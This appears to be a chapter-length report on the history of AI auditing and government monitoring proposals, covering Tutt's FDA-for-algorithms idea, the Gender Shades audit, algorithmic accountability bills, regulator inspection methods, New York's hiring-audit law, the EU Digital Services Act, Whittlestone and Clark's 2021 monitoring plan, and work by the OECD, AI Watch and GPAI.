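From about 2017, lawyers, researchers and campaigners developed a separate line of proposals that started from harm to people subject to AI systems, such as a job applicant rejected by screening software or a teenager whose video app chooses what comes next. The Defense Department can test an AI system before accepting it because the department is the customer, but these people usually had no say in the choice of system and have no way to examine it. Most of the proposals would have had a public authority or an outside auditor examine systems already in use, though one of the earliest would have stopped dangerous systems from going on sale.

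### A drug regulator for algorithms

*An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017) proposed a federal agency modeled on the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether companies may sell a new medicine in the United States. Developers of certain complex and dangerous algorithms would need the agency's approval before selling them. They would have to show that the algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use, and that they had taken satisfactory steps against misuse. The agency could also set performance standards and disclosure rules.

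Scientists often do not know exactly how a drug produces its benefits and harms, so regulators rely on controlled trials. Tutt, a government lawyer writing in a personal capacity, expected the most important algorithms to be just as hard to understand. In 1937 a Tennessee company mixed an antibacterial drug with diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and sold it without testing it for toxicity. More than a hundred people died, many of them children, and Congress authorised the agency to review drugs before sale the following year. Tutt cited this history in arguing that Congress should act on algorithms before a comparable disaster. He answered the objection that it was too early by saying that the technology was moving so fast that "too soon" could become "too late" with almost no time in between.

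He preferred a single agency because the same algorithm might one day drive a car and fly an aircraft, and separate regulators could treat it differently. But this versatility also weakens the comparison with drugs. A drug company runs trials for a particular condition, and a regulator could similarly hold driving software to a stated use. GPT-3 had no single intended use, so an agency would have had to approve a list of uses or find a way to judge the model as a whole. The AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* also warns that certification could become box-ticking, distract from powers that agencies already have, and give companies an opportunity to capture their regulator.

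### The Gender Shades audit

Researchers could test some products without waiting for an agency. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, examined three commercial services that label a photographed face as male or female, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. This task differs from the face recognition that NIST tested because the software does not try to identify anyone. The companies offered the services through APIs, so the researchers needed only the access a customer had.

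They first needed a more balanced set of photographs. In one existing test set, released by NIST, about 80 per cent of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4 per cent were darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, which have many women in parliament and together cover a wide range of skin colours. A dermatologist classified each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale, and the researchers counted the three lightest types as lighter and the other three as darker. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3 per cent of the new set.

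The percentage of faces that each service misclassified was:

| Service | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Microsoft could have truthfully advertised its service as almost 94 per cent accurate on these photographs. Breaking the results down by sex alone would have shown part of the problem, but would still have averaged darker-skinned women with lighter-skinned women, whom the service rarely misclassified.

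Photograph quality could have explained the gap, since the European parliaments tended to publish sharper pictures. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on the South African members alone, whose portraits were consistent and whose skin types varied most. Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8 per cent of the darker-skinned women in that group and nobody else, so picture quality does not fully explain the gap. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was skin colour itself or face shapes and styles of presentation that were rare in the companies' training data.

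When researchers repeated the audit a year later, all three companies had released new versions with smaller gaps, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute. The companies might have improved their products anyway, so this does not prove that the audit caused the change. The audit did show that outsiders with ordinary access could find a serious fault that the companies had not reported. But audits like this often depend on public pressure to get a fault fixed, and a company can prevent the next one by withdrawing its API.

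### The Algorithmic Accountability Act bills

American legislators tried to make companies look for such faults themselves. Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker introduced the first Algorithmic Accountability Act in April 2019, and Wyden presented it as a first step against biased or discriminatory decisions (Congressional Record, 2019). The *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019* would have directed the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, to require organisations that use, store or share personal information to assess the impact of their automated decision systems. The bill died in committee.

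The sponsors tried again in 2022. In *Clarke, Wyden and Booker Introduce Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (2022), they said the new version clarified which algorithms and companies it covered, put effects on consumers first and gave more detail on how to structure reports. This version did not become law either. Wyden and other senators introduced the *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* in June 2025, and it went to the same committee.

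An impact assessment is weaker evidence than an outside audit because the company examines its own system. But it can cover things outsiders cannot see, such as how a bank combines a credit score with a loan officer's judgement.

### How a regulator could inspect a video recommender

In Britain, researchers were working out what a government inspector would do. ISD's *Algorithm Inspection and Regulatory Access* (2020) set out four possible approaches in April. That August, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Reset, an organisation working on digital regulation, brought regulators and researchers together to consider COVID-19 misinformation on social media. The resulting briefing, *Inspecting algorithms in social media platforms* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2020), recommended compulsory powers to obtain three types of evidence: a company's policies on harmful content, the processes by which its staff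 and software apply them, and the outcomes for users. Without such powers, companies could choose what to disclose, and could change or withdraw the data they offered to researchers.

The Ada Lovelace Institute followed this in December 2021 with a survey of six technical methods, written mainly for Ofcom, the British communications regulator. Ofcom might want to know, for example, whether a video app steers 14-year-olds towards videos that promote extreme dieting.

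Ofcom could begin with a user survey, asking teenagers what they have seen. This needs no help from the company, but people forget, and some will be reluctant to answer honestly about dieting. The survey would mainly show Ofcom which topics to investigate. Ofcom could then run a scraping audit, writing a program that visits the app's public web pages every day, searches for dieting terms and copies the results. This would show how much harmful material a search turns up, but not what the app recommends to a particular teenager. A small change in the page layout could also break the program.

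To study the recommendations, Ofcom could use a sock-puppet audit, in which computer programs pose as users. It would create 400 accounts with a stated age of 14 and randomly assign them to two equal groups. The first group would watch every weight-loss video to the end and the second would skip them, but the accounts would otherwise behave identically. Reviewers would then judge whether each video the accounts received promotes extreme dieting, without knowing which account received it.

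Say that 60 of the 200 accounts in the first group receive at least one such video among their first 200 recommendations, compared with 20 of the 200 in the second. The difference is 30 per cent minus 10 per cent, or 20 percentage points, with a 95 per cent margin of error of:

- 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 200 + 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.076

The true difference is therefore probably between about 12 and 28 points. Because only the viewing behaviour differed, Ofcom could conclude that showing an interest in weight loss causes the app to recommend more of the harmful videos. For this estimate, it has to count accounts rather than the 80,000 recommendations, because each recommendation depends on what the same account watched earlier.

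Real teenagers do not finish every weight-loss video, however, so the experiment does not show how many children the app affects. *Model-based Algorithmic Auditing of Social Media AI Algorithms* (Srba, Pecher and colleagues, 2025) points out that sock-puppet audits are also costly, hard to reproduce and hard to transfer to another platform. In a crowd-sourced audit, real users install software that records what they see. The news organisation The Markup paid more than 2,000 Americans to do this on Facebook and YouTube, but it had to keep rewriting its code as Facebook's pages changed. These tools have so far worked on desktop computers, which would be a serious gap in a study of teenagers who use phones.

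With legal powers, Ofcom could instead require the company to build an API that supplies anonymised recommendations from the accounts of real under-18s. This API audit would not rely on invented teenagers, but Ofcom would still need to check that the data matched what the real users saw on their screens.

A code audit might explain the pattern. Inspectors could read the software, or a plain-English description of its steps, and learn that it favours the videos people watch for longest. They would be unlikely to find an instruction to promote dieting videos, because harmful behaviour usually results from the algorithm and its data together. Even the engineers at large companies rarely understand how every part of a platform works. Interviews and internal documents could reveal more, for instance if staff had noticed the pattern and management had decided not to change it.

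### Outside auditors and language models

Some of these methods work without the company's consent, but the company usually decides whether an auditor gets further access. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, looked at how other fields, including finance and environmental regulation, organise outside audits, and concluded that audits alone were unlikely to make AI companies accountable and that much depended on the institutions around them. An auditor has a reason to be lenient if the company chooses and pays it, and even a strict audit may change nothing if nobody has to act on the findings.

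Mökander, Schuett and colleagues extended auditing to language models in *Auditing large language models* (February 2023), which proposed three layers of audit. For the symptom chatbot, a governance audit would examine how the developer of the underlying model manages risk. A model audit would test that model after pre-training and before release, and an application audit would examine the chatbot that patients use. Each audit would inform the others. If the model auditors found that the model often invented drug doses, for example, the application auditors would know to check the chatbot for the same problem.

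The middle layer comes close to what other researchers were proposing for frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability existing at the time. The two approaches still had different priorities:

| Question | Audit and inspection | Frontier testing |
|---|---|---|
| What would testers measure? | Mainly the effects of a system in use | Mainly what a model could do, even if nobody has yet used it that way |
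| Who would test? | Regulators, independent auditors and researchers, with a say for affected groups | Developers and technical specialists, working from expert accounts of how an attack might happen |
| With what access? | Public access at first, then data and documents under legal powers | Access to the model before release, at first mostly by agreement with the developer |
| To what end? | Correcting harm and enforcing the law | Delaying or changing a dangerous model |

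### What each side gets right about the other

Advocates of auditing object that frontier tests separate a model from the people it affects. Several speakers, some from AI companies, made this point at a 2024 workshop reported in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025). Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind described a review that found most evaluations examined models in isolation. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University gave the example of AI-written phishing emails, a threat that is hard to reduce without considering how users behave. He suggested measuring how much more efficient a model makes the criminals who send them. Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University said that frontline workers and community members rarely have a meaningful role in designing the measurements, even when researchers invite them to take part.

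A frontier tester can reply that nobody has yet suffered some of these harms, so there is no affected group to consult. An auditor who samples ordinary conversations might have to read millions to find one in which the model gives serious help with a weapon, whereas a specialist can ask for that help directly. If the harm is irreversible, an audit after release may find it too late.

That reply is weaker against auditing before release, which both Tutt and Mökander and colleagues wanted. It also doesn't address whether testers have legal power, and a tester who depends on a developer's goodwill can lose access after asking for too much. The EU's AI Act later extended legal duties to providers of general-purpose models, so legal power is not tied to one kind of test.

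Measuring the decisions a system actually makes is the better starting point for common harms such as biased hiring, but the case for testing capabilities before release is stronger for rare and catastrophic harms.

### Where audits became law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain a yearly independent bias audit and publish a summary. The main figure is an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool advances 30 per cent of women and 50 per cent of men, the ratio for women is 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

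The audits cover race, ethnicity and sex but not disability, an example of how auditors, like frontier testers, can end up measuring what is easiest. Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology told the National Academies workshop that when advocates asked about the omission, they were told that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure.

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether their tools fall under the law, so a missing report does not prove a violation, and violations are hard to detect. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same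 companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives regulators much stronger powers. The largest online platforms and search engines must assess the risks their services create and pay for an independent audit every year. The European Commission can demand data and explanations of algorithms, inspect a company's premises, and impose fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. It gets technical help from the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which opened in Seville in April 2023 as part of the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Methods are still developing. *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?* (Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from the Joint Research Centre and elsewhere, reviews the options.

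Selected reports from the yearly audits, covering the profiling of minors, recommender systems and targeted advertising, used inconsistent methods and lacked technical depth on AI systems. The platforms also choose and pay their auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient.

The Commission's own investigations have had more effect. In December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including autoplay and its personalised recommender, breached the Act.

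## Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 plan for government monitoring of AI

In August 2021 Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark proposed that governments continuously monitor the whole field of AI, much as statistical offices track prices. The audits that campaigners and researchers proposed, by contrast, examine one system or company at a time. Whittlestone was a researcher at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to humanity's survival. Clark was a co-founder of Anthropic and had been policy director at OpenAI.

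### The 2020 forerunner

Clark had also co-written *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report with 59 authors that appeared in April 2020. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) noted that more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but that outsiders had little means of checking whether the organisations followed them. They wanted developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning statements precise enough for evidence to count for or against them. For example, a company's claim that its translation software deletes customers' documents within a day is easier to check than a claim that the software is safe. They acknowledged that the public usually cares more about broad claims, which are harder to verify.

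The report made ten recommendations. One was a task force to work out how to conduct and pay for third-party audits, in which an auditor could see trade secrets and personal data that a company had good reason not to publish. Another was for developers to share information about AI incidents, cases where a system behaved unexpectedly and did harm or could have. Reporting a failure embarrasses only the company that reports it, but its competitors also learn from it, so Brundage and colleagues suggested that a neutral organisation collect the reports under a confidentiality agreement and remove the names. They also asked governments to fund much more computing power for universities, so that researchers with no financial stake could check companies' claims about large systems. In December 2021, some of them wrote about incident sharing and auditing again in *Science* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues,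 *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*).

Most of the 2020 recommendations were for developers, with the government mainly providing money, whereas the 2021 plan made the government the main actor.

### The argument for a standing capacity

Whittlestone and Clark start from the premise that AI keeps surprising governments. Their examples are the spread of face recognition through companies such as Clearview AI, deepfake videos, biased vision and language software, and recommender systems that radicalise viewers. Companies had released these technologies into mostly unregulated markets before governments could examine them.

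Their second premise is that much of the information governments lack already exists. AI researchers publish their scores on shared benchmarks and put most of their papers online for free, so a government could see which abilities are improving and who is working on them. For example, computer vision made up 31.7 per cent of the AI papers posted to one large online archive in 2020. The technologies then causing trouble had also been in research for well over a decade, and scaling laws gave a rough idea of what larger systems could do.

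The third premise is that a permanent team would use this information better than an occasional meeting of experts, partly because companies keep updating their products and a single audit soon goes out of date. Whittlestone and Clark therefore saw the Gender Shades study and NIST's 2019 study of face recognition as models to build on, but wanted continuous results instead of occasional reports.

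Whittlestone and Clark concluded that governments should build their own capacity to monitor AI. Officials who work beside policymakers are more likely to measure what policymakers need, and a government that owns its tools can reuse them for new questions. The work would also train civil servants who understand the technology and can advise other departments. Universities and contractors could do some of it, as long as the government set the objectives and kept the main datasets, search tools and indexes.

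The second premise is well supported, at least for published research. The first is weaker as an argument for more measurement. NIST had long been testing face recognition, yet Whittlestone and Clark list the spread of face recognition among the things that caught governments unprepared. Governments could not have learned from the error rates NIST measured which police forces were buying the software. That is a reason to measure the use of AI as well as its accuracy, which the plan would do. But the example also suggests that governments can have good information about a technology and still be slow to act.

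### Deployed systems and new capabilities

The plan would have governments measure two things, one of which is the AI systems already in use. A government could run commercial products against existing datasets to look for bias and test whether they remain accurate in unfamiliar conditions. Where no good test exists, it could create one. Whittlestone and Clark suggest recording speech in different regional accents, which would show whether voice recognition works as well for speakers from Glasgow as for speakers from London.

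A government would also monitor new capabilities, including those that have not yet left the laboratory. It would track benchmark scores and, for each field, the number of papers and the money, data and compute going into it. It could also choose a few areas that matter to it and study them closely. British officials might assess how well AI can diagnose disease, work out which National Health Service data would help, and run a competition to improve it. A security ministry might follow software that recognises the same pedestrian on different cameras, or that attacks other software without human direction. If research on AI for cyberattacks suddenly increased, the government could spend more on defence.

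Some fields, such as robotics, are difficult to track in this way. Robots break, laboratories differ, and experiments are expensive, so results from different teams are rarely comparable. From 2015 to 2017, Amazon held a yearly competition in which robots picked items from shelves and put them away. As Whittlestone and Clark understood it, the company ended the competition because progress had been slower than it hoped. They thought governments should consider paying for better robotics tests, since progress could affect both jobs and military power.

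### How to measure fragility with ImageNet

Their most concrete proposal uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers have long used to test image recognition software. The software names the main object in each photograph, and its score is the percentage it gets right. Researchers have since made harder versions. ImageNet-R contains renditions of the same kinds of object, such as a cartoon or sculpture of a bear. ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that the image recognition systems of the time tended to get wrong.

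A government could record the best scores on all three tests every year and calculate a gap for each harder version:

- gap = accuracy on standard photographs − accuracy on the harder version

A large gap means that the software is fragile, because it does well on familiar kinds of picture and much worse when the pictures change. Suppose the best systems score as follows (the figures are invented):

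| Year | Standard photographs | Renditions | Difficult photographs | Gap, renditions | Gap, difficult photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 36% | 6% | 40 points | 70 points |
| 2 | 86% | 41% | 10% | 45 points | 76 points |
| 3 | 88% | 60% | 45% | 28 points | 43 points |

Between the first and second years, errors on standard photographs fall from 24 to 14 per cent, a reduction of about 42 per cent, but errors on renditions fall only from 64 to 59 per cent, or about 8 per cent, and both gaps widen. The software has become more capable without becoming much more robust, so officials would have reason to fund research on robustness and to avoid relying on the software in unfamiliar conditions. An official who followed only the standard score might conclude that the software was nearly ready for use in traffic cameras. In the third year, the software improves a great deal on the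 pictures it used to get wrong, but the standard score barely moves, so the same official might think that progress had stalled.

The same gap in scores can represent very different increases in errors. When a score drops from 96 to 86 per cent, the error rate becomes three and a half times as high, but when it drops from 50 to 40 per cent, the error rate rises by only a fifth. All three tests also need to cover the same categories of object, or the gap may only show that some objects are easier to recognise than others. Researchers chose the photographs in ImageNet-A because existing systems failed on them, so a large initial gap is partly a result of that selection.

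Anyone can download these tests, unlike NIST's secret photographs, so a developer can close the gap just by training on similar pictures. A traffic ministry would also need a harder version of its own, because it cares more about rain and glare than about cartoons.

### Six uses, eight pilots and an ordinary customer's access

Whittlestone and Clark describe six uses for the results:

| Use | Example |
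|---|---|
| Checking compliance | Retesting a product after each update against an agreed limit on bias |
| Encouraging better products | Publishing a ranking of the fairest systems, or an energy label for AI |
| Improving impact assessments | Agreeing on measures of safety and fairness that every assessor can use |
| Comparing countries | Finding the fields in which a country leads or lags |
| Directing research money | Funding a field where scores are rising quickly but few people work |
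| Early warning | Noticing which companies are using very large amounts of compute |

Whittlestone and Clark also list eight pilot projects. Five concern bias, competitiveness or the adoption of AI. A government could find out which groups of people AI datasets leave out, compare its country's research with that of others, fund better tests in commercially important fields, track which work tasks AI is taking over, and count the AI systems in each sector of the economy. The other three are competitions to measure either progress in areas such as industrial robotics or weaknesses in vision software, a national record of harm caused by AI, and a study of who controls the talent, data and compute needed for AI.

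None of the pilots would test whether a general-purpose model could help someone build a weapon. Whittlestone and Clark were aware of such dangers and mentioned "strategically transformative capabilities" in their introduction. But they gave far more space to everyday policy. The AI safety institutes of 2023 made dangerous capabilities one of their main concerns.

The institutes also reversed the plan's position on access. Whittlestone and Clark specify in a footnote that governments would study what is commercially available and not seek more information from a company than an ordinary customer could expect. They make a partial exception for security, where companies and governments might share confidential information about emerging threats. Limiting governments to customer access made the plan easy to start, because a government could buy an account and begin testing without a new law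 or an agreement with the developer. But it also confined officials to released models and to whatever the developer chose to publish about how it trained them.

### Early warning from compute

Whittlestone and Clark reasoned that a language model's potential for benefit and harm grows with the compute used to train it. A government that knew where the largest training runs were taking place would therefore know which companies were likely to release powerful systems. They suggested estimating compute from published papers. The limit on access is the biggest problem for this early-warning idea.

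This was possible for GPT-3. According to a rule of thumb from research on scaling laws, training takes about six calculations for each weight and each token, a token being a word or part of one. For GPT-3's 175 billion weights and about 300 billion tokens of training text, that gives:

- 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ calculations

An official could have worked this out from the paper that introduced GPT-3, but would have had little time to use the answer. OpenAI published the paper in May 2020 and began offering access to the model in June.

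By 2023 the calculation had become impossible for some of the most important models. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) points out that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. Using GPT-4 did not give customers access to these figures, so an early-warning system would have needed OpenAI to report them, either voluntarily or because the law required it.

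### Weaknesses of the plan

Whittlestone and Clark foresaw that their plan could fail if a government set up a "measurement body" with no link to the officials who make decisions, because nobody would use its figures. They proposed starting with small projects that a particular department had asked for. This suits questions such as which jobs AI is changing, because an employment ministry already wants the answer. It suits early warning less well, because a body that takes all its tasks from existing departments could do useful work for years and still miss an important new capability that none of them had thought to ask about.

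The plan also includes no cost or staff numbers and names no agency to do the work, which could be done by anything from an existing team with extra money to a new department. It proposes no new legal powers and does not specify what results would require anyone to act. Whittlestone and Clark explained that these details would depend on the country and that they wanted to talk to policymakers first. That was reasonable for a first paper, but the National Security Commission on AI had attached draft laws to its proposals five months earlier. The missing details also make it hard to tell whether a government has adopted the plan, since almost any office that collects AI statistics could claim to have done so.

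Clark's position at Anthropic is another reason for caution. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2024), he dates the company's founding to 2021, the year of the paper, and the paper thanks Dario Amodei, its chief executive, for his comments. AI companies can benefit from public measurement because a good place in a government ranking is free advertising and a taxpayer-funded test saves them from developing their own. Clark acknowledged the second benefit in *Securing U.S. Leadership in Emerging Compute Technologies* (2022), his testimony to a Senate committee, where he said that Anthropic generally tried to use every outside test and added, "We really can't get enough of them." A company can also easily support a plan that requires it to provide nothing beyond what its customers already get.

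Whittlestone and Clark warned that if governments stayed out of setting standards, industry would end up assessing itself, which is partly why they insisted on a government team. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) likewise object that relying on industry for technical standards leaves private companies to make value judgements that belong to democratically accountable bodies. However, their solution gives private organisations a larger role than the 2021 plan did. In a regulatory market, as Brundage and colleagues had described it in 2020, the government decides what outcomes it wants and private organisations compete to design and carry out the oversight.

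The conflict of interest does not by itself undermine the case for monitoring. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which does not sell AI, later accepted much of the argument and added compulsory disclosure, which Whittlestone and Clark had left out.

### The three predictions

Whittlestone and Clark ended with three predictions of what would happen "over the coming years" if governments did not adopt their proposal:

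1. Companies would take advantage of the lack of monitoring to release AI that harms third parties, and governments would not have the tools to respond.
2. Companies would know more and more about AI that governments did not. New products would take policymakers by surprise, and they would respond with hurried, imprecise and uninformed laws.
3. Others would fill the information gap. Most likely, the private sector would fund organisations to measure AI in ways that suited narrow commercial interests better than the public's.

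### Later use of the plan

The paper received some press coverage. In the week it came out, VentureBeat discussed it alongside the European Union's proposed AI law and the public registers in which Amsterdam and Helsinki listed the algorithms they used. Whittlestone and Clark themselves account for most of the documented use of the paper.

In his Senate testimony of September 2022, Clark asked for more investment in the "measurement and monitoring" of AI at home and abroad. His argument relied heavily on competition with China, and his evidence illustrates what the plan's methods can produce. Using published papers, he showed that the Chinese company Huawei had produced the first public replication of GPT-3 within a year, and that Chinese teams had written 58 per cent of the top papers on recognising the same person across different cameras. He also went further than the 2021 paper by asking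 the government to support testing through NIST before release as well as after it.

Whittlestone and Clark worked together again on *Future of compute review* (2022), evidence submitted to a British government review of computing. Clark developed the argument about metrics in *Information Markets and AI Development* (2023), a handbook chapter with a section on ImageNet and its variations. In a 2023 online comment, Clark wrote that people could expect Anthropic's policy team to be "roughly outlining" the plan when it met policymakers. Anthropic also cited the paper in *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* (2023), a memo asking Congress for more NIST funding. These sources show that Clark and Anthropic promoted the plan, but not that any government acted on it.

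Whittlestone, who had moved to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, soon proposed access beyond the original limit. In June 2023, Mulani and Whittlestone's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* called for a pilot in which leading AI companies would share information with the British government's Office for Artificial Intelligence, so that the government could see risks and opportunities before they reached the market.

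The following month, the Ada Lovelace Institute made the fullest use of the plan by anyone other than Whittlestone and Clark. Its report, which the British culture department helped to fund but did not endorse as policy, adopted their definitions of measurement and monitoring, their comparison with inflation statistics, and their advice to start with small pilots. The institute also checked who was already monitoring AI and found that several efforts depended on volunteers or on what companies chose to publish. The research group Epoch, for instance, had compiled data on more than 500 notable models but could not include models that developers kept secret.

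The institute therefore wanted the government to use powers that private researchers lack. The government could require companies to report facts such as training compute in a standard form, and require cloud computing providers to help. A central body could deal directly with the developers of foundation models, so that they did not receive separate demands from the regulators of medicine, finance and other sectors. The institute proposed three immediate pilots: a national record of AI harms, regular statistics on compute, and a request that companies tell the government before they begin large training runs. Such notice would have warned officials about a model before it existed, which they could not learn from a published paper or a customer account.

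A more recent proposal, *The Closing Window* (2026), calls on governments to make developers report their models' capabilities, safety incidents and stocks of hardware, and to protect employees who reveal problems. Governments would use this information to judge when to restrain AI development, a far more drastic purpose than any of the six Whittlestone and Clark described.

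## Monitoring by the OECD, the European Commission's research centre and the Global Partnership on AI

Bodies shared by many governments were already doing some of the monitoring that Whittlestone and Clark asked for in 2021. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which compiles statistics and policy standards for its mostly rich member countries, was tracking AI policies, research and investment. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) ran a project called AI Watch for the EU. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) brought together experts from its member countries.

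### The OECD's policy database and classification framework

In May 2019 OECD countries adopted a Recommendation on AI, which the OECD calls the first intergovernmental standard on the subject. The Recommendation is not binding, so a public record of what each country does about it is useful. The OECD opened one in February 2020, the OECD.AI Policy Observatory website. It combines a database of national AI policies with charts of research papers, venture capital, jobs and skills, and much of the data comes from companies and universities. An official drafting a national strategy could look up what Canada had tried and whether investment there was growing. But counts of research papers measure how active researchers are, and officials can learn little from them about what the researchers' systems can do.

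In February 2022 the OECD (2022) added its *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems*, the work of a group of outside experts and officials. A virtual assistant, a self-driving car and a program that recommends videos to children carry different risks, and the framework gives officials a common way to describe them under five headings. For the symptom chatbot, an official might record:

| Heading | Entry for the chatbot |
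|---|---|
| People and planet | Patients use it, and can choose to see a doctor instead |
| Economic context | Healthcare, in 40 clinics |
| Data and input | Messages that patients type, which include health details |
| AI model | A language model that another company trained |
| Task and output | Gives advice, which no doctor checks first |

A health ministry could see from the last entry that this chatbot deserves a closer look. The ministry would still have to find out for itself how often the advice is dangerous, because officials can fill in the form from documents without running the system. The OECD intended the framework as a basis for public registers of AI systems, incident reports and more detailed versions for particular industries. A British project to classify healthcare AI had drawn on it before the launch.

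The framework describes systems in a particular setting, which made it awkward to apply to GPT-3. The same model could be used in a chatbot, a translation tool and a program that writes advertisements. Each would need its own form, and none of the forms would record what else the model could do.

### AI Watch and the readiness scale

The European Commission launched AI Watch in December 2018. Its job under the EU's coordinated plan on AI was to monitor how the plan was carried out. Its staff compared national strategies, estimated investment, surveyed the use of AI in public services and studied how research teams compete on benchmarks. For AI capabilities, its instructions were to rely on reports in the literature "and not direct testing of AI technology".

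Its most original work tried to determine whether AI technologies were ready to use, which a record benchmark score does not show. *Revisiting Technology Readiness Levels for relevant Artificial Intelligence technologies* (Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues, 2022) updated a report first published in 2020. It used a nine-point scale that NASA developed for space technology and the Commission later adapted for research funding. At levels 1 to 4, a technology exists as an idea or in the laboratory. At levels 5 and 6, engineers try it in conditions that resemble real ones. At levels 7 to 9, it moves from a prototype in real use to a finished product proven in use.

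An AI technology's readiness level depends on how much the system is supposed to do, so AI needs a further measure. A robot that vacuums a floor is at level 9 and already on sale, but one that also picks up the toys, dusts the shelves and puts everything back is much further from being sold. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues therefore arranged versions of each technology, such as machine translation, from narrow to broad, with each version able to do everything the narrower ones could, and rated each version separately.

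For each rating, they looked for the most advanced system that any company or research team had built by 2020, although they also cited some papers from 2021. A panel of experts then checked the ratings, and the researchers gave a range where the evidence was unclear or the experts disagreed. For virtual assistants, the result was:

| Version | Readiness | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Typed questions on one subject, with prepared answers | 9 | Customer service chatbots in use |
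| Spoken questions on many subjects | 7 to 9 | Siri, Alexa and similar products, still being improved |
| Open-ended conversation, with knowledge of the user and anticipation of their needs | 1 to 3 | Research only |

A minister told only that virtual assistants had reached level 9 would not know that this was true of a program that sells train tickets but not of one that could discuss any subject. The size of the drop between the second and third rows also matters. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues took a steep drop as a sign that researchers still had to discover something, and a gentle slope as a sign that the main ideas already existed. Redrawing the chart every few years would make it a form of monitoring. Their historical version shows the second row climbing from research in the 1990s to finished products in the 2010s.

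ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the same year as the report, and could discuss almost any subject, though it did not at first anticipate its users' needs. The chart had identified the important gap, and Martínez-Plumed and colleagues had written that the rating in the third row might soon rise quickly because companies were investing so much. But a government that took the rating of 1 to 3 as a forecast would have been badly surprised. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues acknowledged this weakness, writing that people are "terribly bad" at predicting which capabilities will become real, even in the short term.

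The report also rated large models such as GPT-3. It put them high on the scale for language tasks, at 3 to 5 for work that combines text with images or sound, and at 1 to 3 for reasoning and common sense. The evidence came from published papers, including some by the models' developers. For face recognition in difficult conditions, the researchers cited NIST's tests, which they thought justified placing the participating systems at level 7. No agency was running an equivalent test of language models, so AI Watch had much less independent evidence for them.

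The checking was also fairly weak. The report calls the panel independent, but at least ten of its members worked at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, as did three of the nine authors. One person is listed as both author and panellist. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues accepted that a larger group and a formal method for reaching consensus would make the ratings more reliable.

They hoped eventually to base ratings on benchmark scores, but explained that an overall score can hide failures on hard cases. For example, face recognition software might identify 700 of 1,000 people correctly in a test with 700 clear photographs and 300 blurred ones. If every mistake involves a blurred photograph, the software may be ready for clear photographs and useless for blurred ones. They suggested requiring a much higher score, such as 99 per cent, but this helps only if the test contains enough hard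 cases. If only 10 of the 1,000 photographs were blurred, the software could fail on all of them and still score 99 per cent.

The report was written for applicants for research funding and the officials who judge their applications. EU funding calls often specify a readiness level, which can tempt applicants to solve a very narrow version of a problem and report a high level. Rating the breadth of the solution as well makes this easier to spot.

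AI Watch has since become less of a monitoring service. The JRC warns on its *AI Watch* page that the data in its national dashboards dates from 2020. By November 2025 the JRC was using the name for its AI research hub, which includes work on how quickly different industries adopt AI.

### The Global Partnership on AI

Canada and France led the creation of GPAI in June 2020, with 15 founding members including the United States, Britain, India and the EU. Its experts worked in four groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Research centres in Montreal and Paris, and later Tokyo, supported the groups and were funded by their own governments. GPAI mostly produced reports and practical projects for its members, so it contributed less to measurement than the OECD or AI Watch.

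GPAI also spent much time on its own organisation. The OECD hosted its secretariat under an agreement with Canada and France that was due to end in December 2023. Members tried and failed to negotiate a replacement that year, according to GPAI (2024), so they extended the agreement by six months. A working group, initially of 18 members, then met five times and proposed either moving the secretariat out of the OECD or merging with the OECD's own AI work, and GPAI chose to merge.

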